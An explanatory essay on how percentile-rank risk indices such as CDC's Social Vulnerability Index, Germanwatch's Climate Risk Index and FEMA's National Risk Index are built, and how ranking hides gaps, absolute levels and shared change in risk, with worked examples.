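# Percentile-rank risk indices and what they hide about absolute risk

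## How a percentile-rank risk index is built and what it discards

A percentile-rank risk index scores each member of a group by the share of other members that appear less risky. The members may be counties, haulage companies, defendants or software flaws. A score of 90 means that about 90 per cent of the group appears less risky. Public agencies and private firms publish such indices for natural hazards, road safety, criminal justice and computer security, mostly because they have to compare many members at once using evidence measured in different units.

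The score gives only a rank, so on its own it doesn't measure absolute risk. Absolute risk is the size of a risk in its own units, such as probability per year, expected deaths or expected dollars lost. A county at the 90th percentile may expect a thousand deaths a year or a thousandth of one, depending on the other counties in the list. How much this matters depends on how the reader will use the score and how it was calculated, since "percentile" can refer to several quite different methods.

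### From indicators to a rank of ranks

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a standard manual for this kind of work. It defines an indicator as a quantitative or qualitative measure, derived from observed facts, that can reveal relative positions in some area. A risk indicator measures a danger or its consequences, such as a county's expected flood deaths or a haulier's crashes per million miles. A composite index combines several indicators into a single number, always following some model of how they fit together, even if nobody has written the model down. The OECD concedes that this modelling owes more to craftsmanship than to accepted scientific rules. It sets out ten steps for doing it carefully, from a theoretical framework through missing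 data and sensitivity tests to the final chart. In a percentile-rank index, most of the consequences come from five operations: choosing the indicators, normalising them (putting them on a common scale), weighting them, combining them, and ranking the result.

A percentile rank is the share of a comparison group that scores below a given member, and the comparison group is simply the set of members against which someone computes the rank. The usual formula is

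PR = (r − 1)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of members and r is the member's rank, counted from the lowest risk. The safest member gets 0 and the riskiest gets 1; many publishers multiply by 100. In a group of five, the member ranked third has two of its four companions below it, so its percentile rank is 2/4, or 0.5.

CDC's *About the Data Social Vulnerability Index 2000* uses the formula above and gives tied members the smallest of the ranks they occupy. It is the technical note to an index that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use to identify neighbourhoods likely to need help in a disaster. If 40 of 100 districts have no mobile homes, all 40 share rank 1 and a percentile rank of 0, while a district with a single mobile home takes rank 41 and a percentile rank of 40/99, about 0.40. Another common convention counts half of the tied members as lying below, which would put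 the 40 districts at about 0.20. A third counts all members that are equal or lower, which would put them at 0.40. CDC/ATSDR's *SVI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* follows this third convention, so a score of 0.85 means that 85 per cent of areas are equally or less vulnerable. The conventions agree closely when there are tens of thousands of areas and few ties, but not on an indicator where many members have a value of zero.

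The Social Vulnerability Index shows how a percentile-rank index is built, although it measures vulnerability, which is only one ingredient of disaster risk. According to the documentation for the 2022 edition, the CDC and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry start with 16 variables from census surveys, including poverty, unemployment, disability, crowding and lack of a car. They convert each variable to a percentile rank across all census tracts, which are small subdivisions of counties. They then add up the percentile ranks within each of four themes and rank the tracts on each sum. Finally, they add the four theme sums together and rank the tracts on the total to get the published overall score.

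These steps assign no explicit weights, but because each variable counts once in the grand total, a theme counts in proportion to its number of variables. Three of the themes have five variables each, and the fourth, racial and ethnic minority status, has one. The OECD warns that weighting variables equally can give unequal weights to the dimensions that group them.

### Ranking and its alternatives

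The index loses most of the information at normalisation, the step that lets the builder add up quantities in different units. Ranking is one of several ways to normalise.

| Method | Formula | Gaps within one indicator | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | (r − 1)/(n − 1) | Lost | The order of the comparison group |
| Min-max scaling | (x − min)/(max − min) | Kept in proportion | The group's lowest and highest values |
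| z-score | (x − mean)/standard deviation | Kept in proportion | The group's average and spread |
| Distance to a fixed reference | x/reference | Kept in proportion | A target or standard from outside |

Min-max scaling sets the lowest observed value to 0 and the highest to 1, and places the other values proportionally between them. A z-score counts how many standard deviations a member lies from the group's mean. Distance to a reference divides each value by a benchmark. The OECD's possible benchmarks include a policy target, an outside country, the group's average and the group's leader. Only the policy target and the outside country stay fixed when the group changes, which is what matters for questions about absolute risk. A fixed-standard score, which a grader awards against stated criteria, also doesn't depend on how others perform.

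A worked example in the handbook shows how ranking differs from min-max scaling, using mean years of schooling in 23 countries. Hungary, at 9.1 years, is 0.7 years ahead of Austria, at 8.4, but ranks only one place higher. Japan and the Czech Republic, tied at 9.5 years, are just 0.1 years ahead of the Netherlands, Ireland and the United Kingdom, tied at 9.4, but rank three places higher. The min-max scores reflect the sizes of these gaps, with Austria at 0.27 and Hungary at 0.41, compared with 0.47 for the Netherlands and 0.49 for Japan. A difference in rank depends on how many countries are clustered between two values, regardless of how far apart the values are.

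In measurement theory's terms, converting expected deaths to percentile ranks turns a ratio scale into an ordinal one, and nobody can recover the original values from the ranks. On an ordinal scale, such as restaurant ratings, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences have meaning too. A ratio scale, such as weight or expected deaths, adds a true zero, so it makes sense to call one quantity twice another. Economists often call interval and ratio scales cardinal.

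Percentile ranks discard the size of the differences between values. This loss may be acceptable for a single indicator, but it becomes a problem when an index averages several sets of ranks. An average only makes sense if a step of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the scale, so averaging ranks treats the underlying differences as equal even when they are not.

Grouping percentile ranks into bands discards even more information. Some indices, for example, give 100 points to the top 5 per cent of members and 80 to those between the 85th and 95th percentiles. The OECD observes that percentile bands force categories on the data even when the raw scores hardly vary. Ten districts with almost identical flood risk will still be ranked from "highest" to "lowest".

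### Ranking the inputs or ranking the output

Indices that report percentiles can differ in when the ranking happens. With input ranking, the builder converts each indicator to ranks and then combines the ranks. With output ranking, the builder combines the indicators in their original or rescaled units and ranks only the final result. The Social Vulnerability Index ranks both the individual indicators and the combined result.

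The table shows five hypothetical districts of equal population that face two hazards, floods and heat. The figures are expected deaths per year, except in the last two columns, which show the two kinds of index. The first is the mean of the hazard percentiles (input ranking, before any second ranking), and the second is the percentile rank of total deaths (output ranking).

| District | Flood deaths | Heat deaths | Total | Flood PR | Heat PR | Mean PR | PR of total |
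|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.00 |

District A accounts for 101 of the 125 expected deaths, but input ranking puts it third, behind districts with 9 and 7. This happens because ranking reduces the gap between A and B in the flood column to a single step. A has 96 more flood deaths than B, which adds 0.25 to its score, the same as D gets over E for one extra death. A's score would be the same if its flood toll were 10,000, or if it were 4.1, in which case its total would be 5.1 and third place would be correct.

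Output ranking gets the order right because it adds up deaths before ranking. But the five resulting scores are evenly spaced. A and B are 92 deaths apart and D and E are 2 deaths apart, yet the published scores in each pair differ by 0.25.

Not every cardinal method cures the first problem. Min-max scaling each hazard and averaging the results gives A 0.500 and B 0.515, so B still ranks just above A. Averaging z-scores also puts B ahead, at 0.48 against 0.29. Both methods preserve the relative sizes of the gaps within each hazard, but they rescale the two hazards to a similar spread, even though flood deaths range over 99 and heat deaths over only 4. One heat death therefore counts as much as about 25 flood deaths under min-max scaling and about 28 under z-scores. Dividing both columns by the same fixed reference, such as 10 deaths a year, gives A 5.05 and B 0.45, which keeps the true ratio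 between them. In this example, though, normalisation is unnecessary because both hazards are already measured in deaths a year. In discussing an index of electronic business whose indicators were all percentages of enterprises, the OECD notes that normalising indicators that already share a unit only obscures what the figures mean.

Different weights could improve A's position. If floods carry more than 60 per cent of the weight, A passes C, and above 80 per cent it also passes B. But someone who counts every death equally has no reason to choose those weights except that they give the answer already visible in the raw totals. Combining the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, makes A's position worse. A's heat score of 0 makes the product 0, so A ties with E for last place.

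Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index for Sustainable and Inclusive Wellbeing* and found that the choice of method significantly changed country rankings in their illustrative example. Their main objection to averages is that averaging assumes full substitutability, meaning that a surplus in one dimension can make up for any deficit in another, as if income could offset environmental damage. This objection is serious for wellbeing but much weaker for two columns of expected deaths, because deaths from heat and deaths from flood do belong in one sum. If the inputs are ranked before they are averaged, however, the index trades places in one ranking for places in the other, and no one has a theory of how many flood deaths a place in the heat ranking is worth.

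"Wrong order" has a definite meaning here only because both hazards are measured in deaths. Where indicators share no unit, as with poverty rates and mobile homes, there is no true total to compare with, and we can only ask how much the order depends on the builder's choices. Foster, McGillivray and Seth give an exact test in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indicators*. The order of two members holds under every possible set of weights if and only if the higher-ranked one scores at least as high as the other on every indicator. Their example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which averaged scores for health, education and income. In the 2004 figures, Australia led Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by about the same. Australia scored higher than Sweden on all three components, so no reweighting could reverse their order. Ireland scored higher than Canada on only two,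 and moving 5 percentage points of weight from each of education and income to health was enough to put Canada ahead.

The same test shows which pairwise orderings can change when the indicators are converted to ranks. Foster and colleagues show that an ordering that passes the test also survives any rescaling that preserves the order within each indicator, as conversion to ranks does. On both hazards in the table, B exceeds C, C exceeds D, and D exceeds E. The order of the six pairs among these four districts therefore holds under any weights, with or without ranking. The four pairs that include A all fail the test because A is highest on floods and lowest on heat. A reader who has the underlying indicators can do this check by eye and see that A is the one district whose position is an artefact of the method.

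### When newcomers change the order

Now add two districts: F, with 50 flood deaths and 0.5 heat deaths, and G, with 40 and 0.4. Nothing happens in A to E. The mean percentile ranks become:

| District | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean PR, five districts | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | – | – |
| Mean PR, seven districts | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

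A now ranks above C. This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two members caused by adding or removing a third. Among the original five districts, A stood two places above C on floods and three places below it on heat, so C ranked higher overall. F and G both fall between A and C on floods, which widens A's lead there to four places. On heat, both fall below A, so A remains three places behind C. B still ranks first with 9 expected deaths, above districts with 101, 50.5 and 40.4.

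Output ranking avoids this because each district's total deaths depend only on its own figures, so the original five keep their order whatever districts are added. Their percentiles can still shift. B drops from 0.75 to 0.50 when F and G enter above it, even though it still has 9 deaths.

Summing ranks is the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, in which each voter's last choice earns no points, the next earns one, and each higher choice earns one more. In an index, the indicators correspond to voters and the members to candidates. The OECD reproduces an example by Peter Fishburn in which seven indicators rank four countries, which score 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. If the last-place country is removed and the points are recounted, the other three score 6, 7 and 8 respectively, so their order is reversed. No perfect repair is possible because, by Arrow's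 theorem, no rule for merging several orderings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Reversals have also occurred on leaderboards of language models.

Changing the comparison group in a percentile-rank index can change the order of the areas it ranks. CDC/ATSDR publish the Social Vulnerability Index in two versions, one that ranks areas against the rest of their state and one that ranks them against the whole country. In the 2018 state version, Fulton County, Georgia, scored 0.2658 and ranked 117th among Georgia's 159 counties, counting from the most vulnerable. In the national version, which uses the same census figures, it scored 0.5268 and ranked 125th among the same 159. The score differs because the county is compared with the whole country instead of only Georgia. Its rank within Georgia differs because the underlying variables have different percentile ranks against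 the nation than against the state, and summing them puts the counties in a different order. The shift of eight places is modest, and the agencies tell users which version suits which purpose, but which of two Georgia counties ranks as more vulnerable can still depend on data from other states.

### Gaps, level and shared change

Even when a percentile-rank index orders its members correctly, it discards the size of the gaps between them, the overall level of risk, and any change over time that they all share.

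The gaps matter whenever a decision depends on how much greater one risk is than another. A's expected deaths are eleven times B's, but someone who sees A at 1.00 and B at 0.75 may reasonably guess that A is only somewhat worse. Percentile ranks without ties are always evenly spaced, so they look the same whether one member of a group carries nearly all the risk or risk rises in small, equal steps.

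A percentile-rank index discards the absolute level of risk. If every figure in the first table were divided by 1,000, the five districts together would expect one death every eight years instead of 125 a year, but no percentile would change under input ranking or output ranking. A planner who would build flood defences at the original level of risk might sensibly do nothing at the lower one, but the index would not show which level applied. Because percentiles omit this level, they can't be tested for calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, unless someone first attaches probabilities to them.

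Min-max scores and z-scores also lose the absolute level. If every figure shrinks a thousandfold, these scores stay the same, because the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor. Of the four methods, only distance to a fixed reference gives a different result, with A falling from 5.05 to 0.00505. Anyone who criticizes an index for omitting absolute levels therefore needs to check whether its scale comes from the group or from outside, which the word "percentile" alone doesn't establish.

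Third, the index discards changes over time that all members share. If every district's expected deaths double from one year to the next, each district keeps its percentile. Likewise, if poverty fell by a tenth in every census tract in the United States, the poverty ranks in the Social Vulnerability Index would not change. In a group without ties, percentile ranks always average 0.5, so the index cannot show the group as a whole improving or deteriorating, and one member can move up only if another moves down. A district's rank can therefore rise even as the district becomes safer. If C cuts its total from 7 deaths to 6 while B cuts its total from 9 to 5, C's percentile rank rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

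Index builders can partly capture change shared by all members by scoring each year against a fixed base year. The OECD describes versions of the z-score and min-max scaling that take their mean, spread or extremes from a base year and apply them to later years. Under min-max scaling, a member whose value exceeds the base-year maximum then scores above 1. One could do the same with percentiles by placing this year's members in an earlier year's distribution. The scores would then reflect shared change, except among values above the earlier maximum, which would all get the same top score.

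### The case for ranks

Set against all this, ranks have real advantages, and statisticians who use them are often making a considered choice.

Percentile ranks resist outliers. If A's 100 flood deaths were a typing error for 10, the error would push the min-max flood scores for B, C and D towards zero but leave the percentile ranks unchanged. Ignoring the size of an extreme value is right when the record is faulty, but when the value is real, its size may be the most important fact in the table. The Environmental Sustainability Index takes an intermediate approach, moving values below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th to those limits and leaving the rest as they are.

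Percentile ranks resist outliers, but small errors can change them in the middle of the distribution, where members crowd together. In the schooling data, an error of a tenth of a year could move the Netherlands up two places, past Ireland and the United Kingdom and into a tie with Japan and the Czech Republic. CDC/ATSDR publish margins of error for the estimates behind their index and caution that these are large for tracts with small populations, but they report the percentile as a single figure to four decimal places.

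Ranks also need no common unit and do not depend on the unit chosen for each indicator. An OECD example divides two countries' temperature and humidity by the leading country's values, then averages the results for each country. Between 2003 and 2004, the first country's composite rises very slightly if temperature is in Celsius and falls very slightly if it is in Fahrenheit. Ranks are the same in both units. They are also the same whether income is in dollars or logarithms, a choice that can change every cardinal score. Where the data are ordinal from the start, as with experts' ratings of "low", "medium" and "high", ranking loses no information about the distances between values because the data contain none.

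Some decisions require only the order of the members. An inspectorate that can visit 20 sites out of 1,000 needs to know which 20 are worst, but not how much worse the 20th is than the 21st. The same is true of any fixed budget that must go to the worst-placed members, as long as the order is sound and a visit or grant does roughly as much good in one place as in another. Input and output ranking differ in how sound their orders are. If there is money to protect only one of the five districts, output ranking sends it to A, where there are 101 deaths to prevent, while input ranking sends it to B, where there are 9.

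A ranking cannot determine how large the budget should be or how to divide it among the highest-ranked areas. CDC/ATSDR list several uses for their index, including choosing areas that need emergency shelters and estimating how much food, water and bedding to stock and how many emergency workers to send. A percentile can help planners choose the areas, but to estimate the quantities they need the estimated numbers of people and households underlying each rank, which the agencies publish in other columns of the same database.

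## The Climate Risk Index and the averaging of ranks

The Climate Risk Index ranks countries by the harm extreme weather has done to them. Germanwatch, a German non-governmental organisation that campaigns on climate and development, first published it in 2006. Up to the 2021 edition, the index used input ranking, the method that put the deadliest of the five hypothetical districts third. Germanwatch printed each country's deaths and losses beside its position, so anyone can check how averaging the ranks treated real disasters.

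Despite its name, the index measures past losses. Germanwatch calls these "realised risks", and they are not probabilities of future harm.

### Four ranks and their average

Harmeling (2011), in *Global Climate Risk Index 2012*, sets out the original method. He took each country's weather losses from the records of Munich Re, a reinsurance company, and combined them with population and economic data to get four indicators: deaths, deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, economic losses in dollars, and losses relative to gross domestic product (GDP). He ranked the countries on each indicator, with 1 for the worst hit, and then averaged the ranks:

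score = 1/6 × (rank on deaths) + 1/3 × (rank on deaths per 100,000) + 1/6 × (rank on losses) + 1/3 × (rank on losses relative to GDP)

The country with the lowest score ranks first, as the worst hit. The index averages plain ranks rather than percentile ranks, but within a fixed group each step down the list lowers a percentile rank by the same amount, so averaging percentile ranks would give the same order (ties aside).

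Harmeling used both absolute and relative figures because absolute figures emphasise losses in populous and rich countries, while relative figures bring out the damage to small and poor ones. He gave the relative figures twice the weight. He also converted losses at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for local prices, because a dollar buys more in India than in the United States.

A country that ranks first on both death indicators and 20th on both loss indicators scores 1/6 + 1/3 + 20/6 + 20/3 = 10.5. A country that ranks tenth on all four indicators scores 10, so it counts as worse hit, however many more people died in the first country.

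### Russia's heatwave in the 2010 ranking

Something similar happened in 2010, when a heatwave in Russia killed more than 55,000 people and floods covered much of Pakistan. The table gives Harmeling's figures for six of the ten worst-hit countries, with each country's rank on the indicator in brackets.

| Position | Country | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 | Losses, $ million (PPP) | Losses, % of GDP | Score |
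|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pakistan | 1,891 (3) | 1.10 (6) | 25,316 (2) | 5.42 (2) | 3.50 |
| 2 | Guatemala | 229 (12) | 1.59 (4) | 1,970 (12) | 2.80 (3) | 6.33 |
| 3 | Colombia | 320 (7) | 0.70 (12) | 7,544 (5) | 1.73 (6) | 8.00 |
| 4 | Russia | 56,165 (1) | 39.30 (1) | 5,537 (7) | 0.25 (28) | 11.00 |
| 5 | Honduras | 139 (19) | 1.73 (3) | 220 (31) | 0.65 (16) | 14.67 |
| 9 | China | 2,889 (2) | 0.22 (44) | 33,395 (1) | 0.33 (25) | 23.50 |

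Russia ranked fourth in the Climate Risk Index for 2010, although its 56,165 deaths were 23 times the combined total of the three countries above it. Germanwatch's press release, *Pakistan and Guatemala mostly hit by weather extremes in 2010*, reported Russia's toll in the text but left Russia out of the headline, which named Guatemala, with 229 deaths.

Russia had 245 times as many deaths as Guatemala, 25 times as many deaths per head and nearly three times the losses in dollars. It ranked 11, 3 and 5 places higher on these measures, which gave it a combined lead of 3.67 points after weighting. Guatemala ranked higher only on losses relative to GDP, where its figure was 11 times Russia's. Because many countries' figures fell between the two, Guatemala ranked 25 places higher on that measure, which gave it a lead of 8.33 points after weighting.

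The size of Russia's death toll had almost no effect on its score. If 2,890 people had died there, one more than in China, Russia would still have ranked first on deaths. It would have ranked second on deaths per head, behind the Cook Islands, where three people died out of about 11,000. Its score would have been 11.33, still fourth, so the other 53,275 deaths changed the score by only a third of a point. A higher toll could not have moved Russia up either, because its two loss ranks alone contributed 10.5 points, and Colombia, one place above, had a total of 8.

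It is reasonable to place Guatemala above Russia, since losing 2.8 per cent of a year's GDP is severe for a poor country, but averaging ranks trades off deaths against dollars in a way that nobody would choose. Dominica lost 10.50 per cent of its GDP and Pakistan 5.42 per cent, yet they were only one place apart in the GDP ranking, which made a difference of a third of a point to the score. Because dozens of countries had tiny losses, the difference between 0.01 and 0.00 per cent was 17 places, or 5.67 points. That is more than the gap between Guatemala and Russia, and 17 times the effect of the 53,275 deaths on the score.

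Only an extreme change in the weights would have moved Russia past Pakistan in the ranking. If Germanwatch had kept the one-to-two split between absolute and relative figures, it would have had to raise the weight on deaths from 50 per cent of the total to about 83 per cent.

Some surprising positions come from the index's weights rather than from the ranking step. *Global Climate Risk Index 2020*, by Eckstein, Künzel and colleagues, places India fifth for 2018, even though it had the most deaths (2,081) and the largest losses ($37.8 billion) of the ten worst-hit countries. Japan came first with 1,282 deaths and $35.8 billion in losses because it was well ahead of India on both relative indicators, which carry two-thirds of the weight. An objection to that result is an objection to a stated choice about small and large countries, which has little to do with ranks.

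### Germanwatch's own warnings

Germanwatch has always attached warnings to the index. Eckstein and colleagues write that it is not a full scoring of vulnerability to climate change and that its results should not be extrapolated linearly. Rankings have changed sharply from year to year. None of the ten worst-hit countries of 2010 had been in the top ten for 2009, and two of them, Pakistan and Colombia, had ranked 68th and 100th. Of the ten worst-hit in 2018, only Sri Lanka and Madagascar had been in the top ten the year before.

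Germanwatch also publishes a long-term ranking, based on annual averages over 20 years in older editions and 30 in newer ones. It is steadier than the annual ranking, but a single event can still determine a country's place. For 1991 to 2010, Myanmar ranked second and Honduras third. Harmeling notes that one cyclone in 2008 caused more than 95 per cent of Myanmar's deaths and damage, and that one hurricane in 1998 caused more than 80 per cent of those in Honduras. Bangladesh, which ranked first, suffers repeatedly. The score does not distinguish between these kinds of risk, which a planner would want to treat differently.

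The index excludes slow-onset changes such as sea-level rise, melting glaciers and the spread of deserts, because too little data exists on the harm they do. The old editions also left out indirect effects such as food shortages after a drought, and this mattered most in Africa. According to EM-DAT, an international disaster database, drought affected 6.2 million people in Ethiopia and 7.9 million in Niger in 2010, yet Ethiopia ranked 108th that year and Niger 61st. Harmeling printed these figures, but he judged counts of "affected" people too unreliable to compare across more than 150 countries.

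Missing records distort the order in a similar way. *Climate Risk Index Methodology* (Adil, Eckstein and colleagues, 2025), the guide to the 2026 edition, reports that EM-DAT lists two heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa since 1900, with 71 deaths, against 83 in Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa has had other heatwaves that nobody recorded. The index can't distinguish a country without records from one without disasters. In the 2010 table, more than 40 countries with no recorded losses shared 135th place.

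A country's rank can also change even if its weather stays the same. If its population grows, the same number of deaths means fewer deaths per head, and so a less severe rank.

Germanwatch publishes a ranking despite this because it wants to draw attention to the countries that suffer most. Adil and colleagues say that the index makes climate impacts easier to understand across regions and periods, and that a high position should serve as a "warning signal". Germanwatch times and words the reports for UN climate negotiations, where delegates argue over money for adaptation and losses. These are reasons to publish a simple list, but they do not favour averaging ranks over other ways of producing one. Germanwatch has since changed its method.

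### From ranks to distances

The index did not appear between 2022 and 2024 because Munich Re had discontinued the data, and Germanwatch used the gap to rebuild the index. In *Climate Risk Index Methodology*, the guide to the 2025 edition, Schäfer, Künzel and colleagues (2025) give general reasons for the changes: keeping up with research on risk and vulnerability, widening the index's scope, and better reflecting how badly events affect countries. Germanwatch replaced ranking with distance to a reference, expressing each country's value as a percentage of the worst-hit country's. It also added the number of people affected, which it had left out of earlier editions as unreliable. The 2026 edition changed the scale and the weights again.

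| | Editions to 2021 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss data | Munich Re | EM-DAT | EM-DAT |
| Scale for each indicator | Country's rank | Percentage of leader's value | Logarithm, then distance from leader |
| Weight of deaths (absolute, relative) | 16.7%, 33.3% | 7.5%, 22.5% | 10%, 20% |
| Weight of people affected (absolute, relative) | None | 5%, 15% | 6.7%, 13.3% |
| Weight of economic losses (absolute, relative) | 16.7%, 33.3% | 12.5%, 37.5% | 16.7%, 33.3% |

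Applying the distance method to the 2010 figures with the four old indicators and their weights isolates the effect of the change of scale.

| Country | Published position (ranks) | Score by distance from leader | Position by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4 | 53.6 | 1 |
| Dominica | 63 | 33.4 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 1 | 31.3 | 3 |
| Cook Islands | 40 | 23.2 | 4 |
| China | 9 | 18.8 | 5 |
| Guatemala | 2 | 11.3 | 7 |
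| Colombia | 3 | 9.9 | 8 |

Russia moves to the top, as its death toll would suggest. But Dominica, which had no deaths and lost $100 million, comes second because its losses were 10.5 per cent of GDP, the highest share of any country. Russia's death toll is so large that Pakistan, with 1,891 deaths, gets only 0.6 of the 16.7 points available for death toll, so this indicator hardly affects how the other countries compare with each other.

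The distance method doesn't prevent rank reversal either. Russia leads on both deaths and deaths per head because of a heatwave. Without Russia on the list, China leads on deaths and the Cook Islands on deaths per head. Pakistan's score then rises from 31.3 to 42.1 and it overtakes Dominica, whose score stays at 33.4.

Germanwatch ran into the same sensitivity to extreme values in its own results. In the 2025 edition, Italy, Spain and Greece entered the top ten of the 30-year ranking because of heat deaths in the single year 2022, as Adil and colleagues explain. Their remedy in the 2026 edition was to take the logarithm of each value before measuring the distance. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count equally, so going from 10 deaths to 100 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Here is how the three scales treat deaths alone in 2010:

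| Country | Deaths | Rank | Percentage of leader's value | Percentage of leader's logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 56,165 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| China | 2,889 | 2 | 5.1 | 73 |
| Pakistan | 1,891 | 3 | 3.4 | 69 |
| Guatemala | 229 | 12 | 0.4 | 50 |
| Honduras | 139 | 19 | 0.2 | 45 |

The logarithmic scale is a compromise between the other two. Russia's lead over China in deaths is much larger than Pakistan's lead over Guatemala, but on the logarithmic scale the two leads are similar (27 points and 19). Guatemala's 229 deaths earn it half as many points as Russia. Someone who counts every death equally will find this scale almost as hard to defend as ranks, but it will seem reasonable to someone who wants an order that doesn't depend on one figure, which may itself be badly recorded.

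Adil and colleagues say that the change stops one exceptional year from overshadowing three decades. Whether it does depends on when the logarithm is taken. If it is taken of the 30-year average, 30,000 deaths in one summer and 1,000 deaths in each of 30 years give the same result, and both count for less. The steady toll would get more weight than the sudden one only if the logarithm were taken for each year before averaging.

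### Which countries moved

Puerto Rico, Myanmar and Haiti led the long-term ranking, for 2000 to 2019, in Germanwatch's *Global Climate Risk Index 2021*, the last edition under the old method. ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, reported that Dominica, China and Honduras led it in the 2025 edition, which covered 1993 to 2022. The Philippine broadcaster GMA Network reported that the Philippines went from fourth to tenth, and that seven of the ten worst-hit countries in the one-year ranking for 2022 were high-income. Down To Earth's *Climate disasters have killed 832,000 people and cost $4.5 trillion* lists Dominica, Myanmar and India among the worst hit in the 2026 edition.

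The data source, period, indicators and weights changed along with the scale, so these moves cannot all be attributed to the end of rank averaging. Dominica, for instance, ranked 57th for 1991 to 2010 but had already reached the top ten for 1999 to 2018 under the old method. The clearest evidence that the method itself changed rankings comes from Italy, Spain and Greece, whose moves Germanwatch attributes to the new scale.

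Both new scales still measure countries relative to the group, so neither shows the overall level of harm. Readers have to get that from the totals Germanwatch publishes with the ranking. For example, the International Climate Initiative's *Climate Risk Index 2026* (2025) reports more than 830,000 deaths and $4.5 trillion of direct damage from 1995 to 2024.

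## FEMA's National Risk Index, with percentiles beside dollars

The National Risk Index estimates the yearly cost of 18 natural hazards for each county and census tract in the United States. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters, released the full version in August 2021. FEMA calculates risk in dollars and then ranks the results, whereas the old Climate Risk Index averaged ranks. It publishes both the dollar figure and the percentile.

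The current data, version 1.20, date from December 2025, when FEMA moved them from the index's own website to the Resilience Analysis and Planning Tool (RAPT), a free online map that also shows infrastructure and population (FEMA, 2025). The formula below comes from FEMA's *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023) for version 1.19. Version 1.20 has the same three components but takes its vulnerability data from a different source.

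### From hazards to dollars

The main component is expected annual loss, the average loss in dollars that a community can expect from natural hazards each year. FEMA calculates it separately for buildings, people and agriculture:

expected annual loss = exposure × annualised frequency × historic loss ratio

Exposure is the value of everything the hazard could damage. Annualised frequency is the expected number of events a year, and the historic loss ratio is the share of the exposed value that one event typically destroys. If floods threaten $2 billion of buildings in a county, occur once every ten years and destroy 1 per cent of the value each time, the expected annual loss is $2 billion × 0.1 × 0.01, or $2 million.

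FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* counts each death, or every ten injuries, as a loss of $11.6 million, so that deaths and injuries can be added to building damage. One can dispute that figure, but it makes explicit how the index weighs lives against property, which an average of ranks never does. FEMA then adds up the losses for all 18 hazards. In January 2019, it asked dozens of experts to compare two drafts, one with unitless standardised losses and one with dollars. They thought both were valid but clearly preferred dollars.

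The other two components adjust the loss for the people who live there. Social vulnerability is a community's susceptibility to harm from hazards, and community resilience is its ability to prepare for them and recover. FEMA divides the first by the second and converts the ratio into a "community risk factor":

risk value = expected annual loss × community risk factor

The factors follow a triangular distribution from 0.5 to 2, with a peak at 1. Two communities with the same expected loss can therefore differ at most fourfold in risk value. If FEMA assigns the factors by rank, which is the natural way to give a set of ratios a chosen distribution, a third of communities get a factor below 1 and the median factor is about 1.13.

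The risk value is in dollars, but it is not a forecast of losses. FEMA chose the factor's range of 0.5 to 2 by three-point estimation, a technique for cases where information is scarce, rather than from loss records. It did so because research on how vulnerability changes the impact of disasters is still at an early stage. The factor also depends on how a community compares with others, so the community's risk value can change when only the others have changed, while its expected annual loss stays the same.

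FEMA describes the factor's inputs inconsistently. In the documentation, social vulnerability enters as a national percentile, while *Determining Risk* describes min-max scaling for both vulnerability and resilience. Either way, part of the index is already relative before the final ranking.

That final ranking produces the published score. In an example from FEMA's *Understanding Scores and Ratings*, a census tract with a score of 84.32 has a higher risk value than 84.32 per cent of all US tracts. FEMA ranks counties and tracts separately. A county's risk value is the sum of its tracts' values, so a large urban county can score very high even if most of its tracts score low.

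### How FEMA came to use percentiles

American City & County's *The 10 counties most at risk of natural hazards* described the score in the first versions of the index as unitless and normalised, with min-max scaling of some inputs. FEMA replaced this score with percentiles in version 1.19, which it announced on 30 March 2023 as having a "clear and measurable percentile-based approach for scores" (FEMA, 2023). It made the change so that comparison between communities would be more intuitive (FEMA, *Version 1.19 Change Summary*). Version 1.19 also added the risk value in dollars.

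A hypothetical example shows why FEMA might have wanted percentiles and what they conceal. Suppose the median county expects to lose $10 million a year and county losses are lognormal, meaning their natural logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1.5. With about 3,100 counties, the largest loss would typically be around $1.9 billion.

| Percentile | Expected annual loss, $ million (hypothetical) | Min-max score out of 100 |
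|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| 51 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 68 | 3.6 |
| 98 | 218 | 11 |
| 99 | 328 | 17 |
| Maximum | 1,900 | 100 |

Under plain min-max scaling, half of all counties would score about 0.5 or less out of 100, and planners there would learn little from the score. Percentiles spread the counties out evenly, but equal steps in percentile can represent very different amounts of money. The difference between the 50th and 51st percentiles is $0.4 million, while the difference between the 98th and 99th is $110 million, nearly 300 times as much. The last percentile point covers a range of almost $1.6 billion. Doubling the median county's expected loss would raise it 18 percentile points, while doubling the loss of the county at the 99th percentile would raise it only 0.7 points, even though the dollar increase would be 33 times larger.

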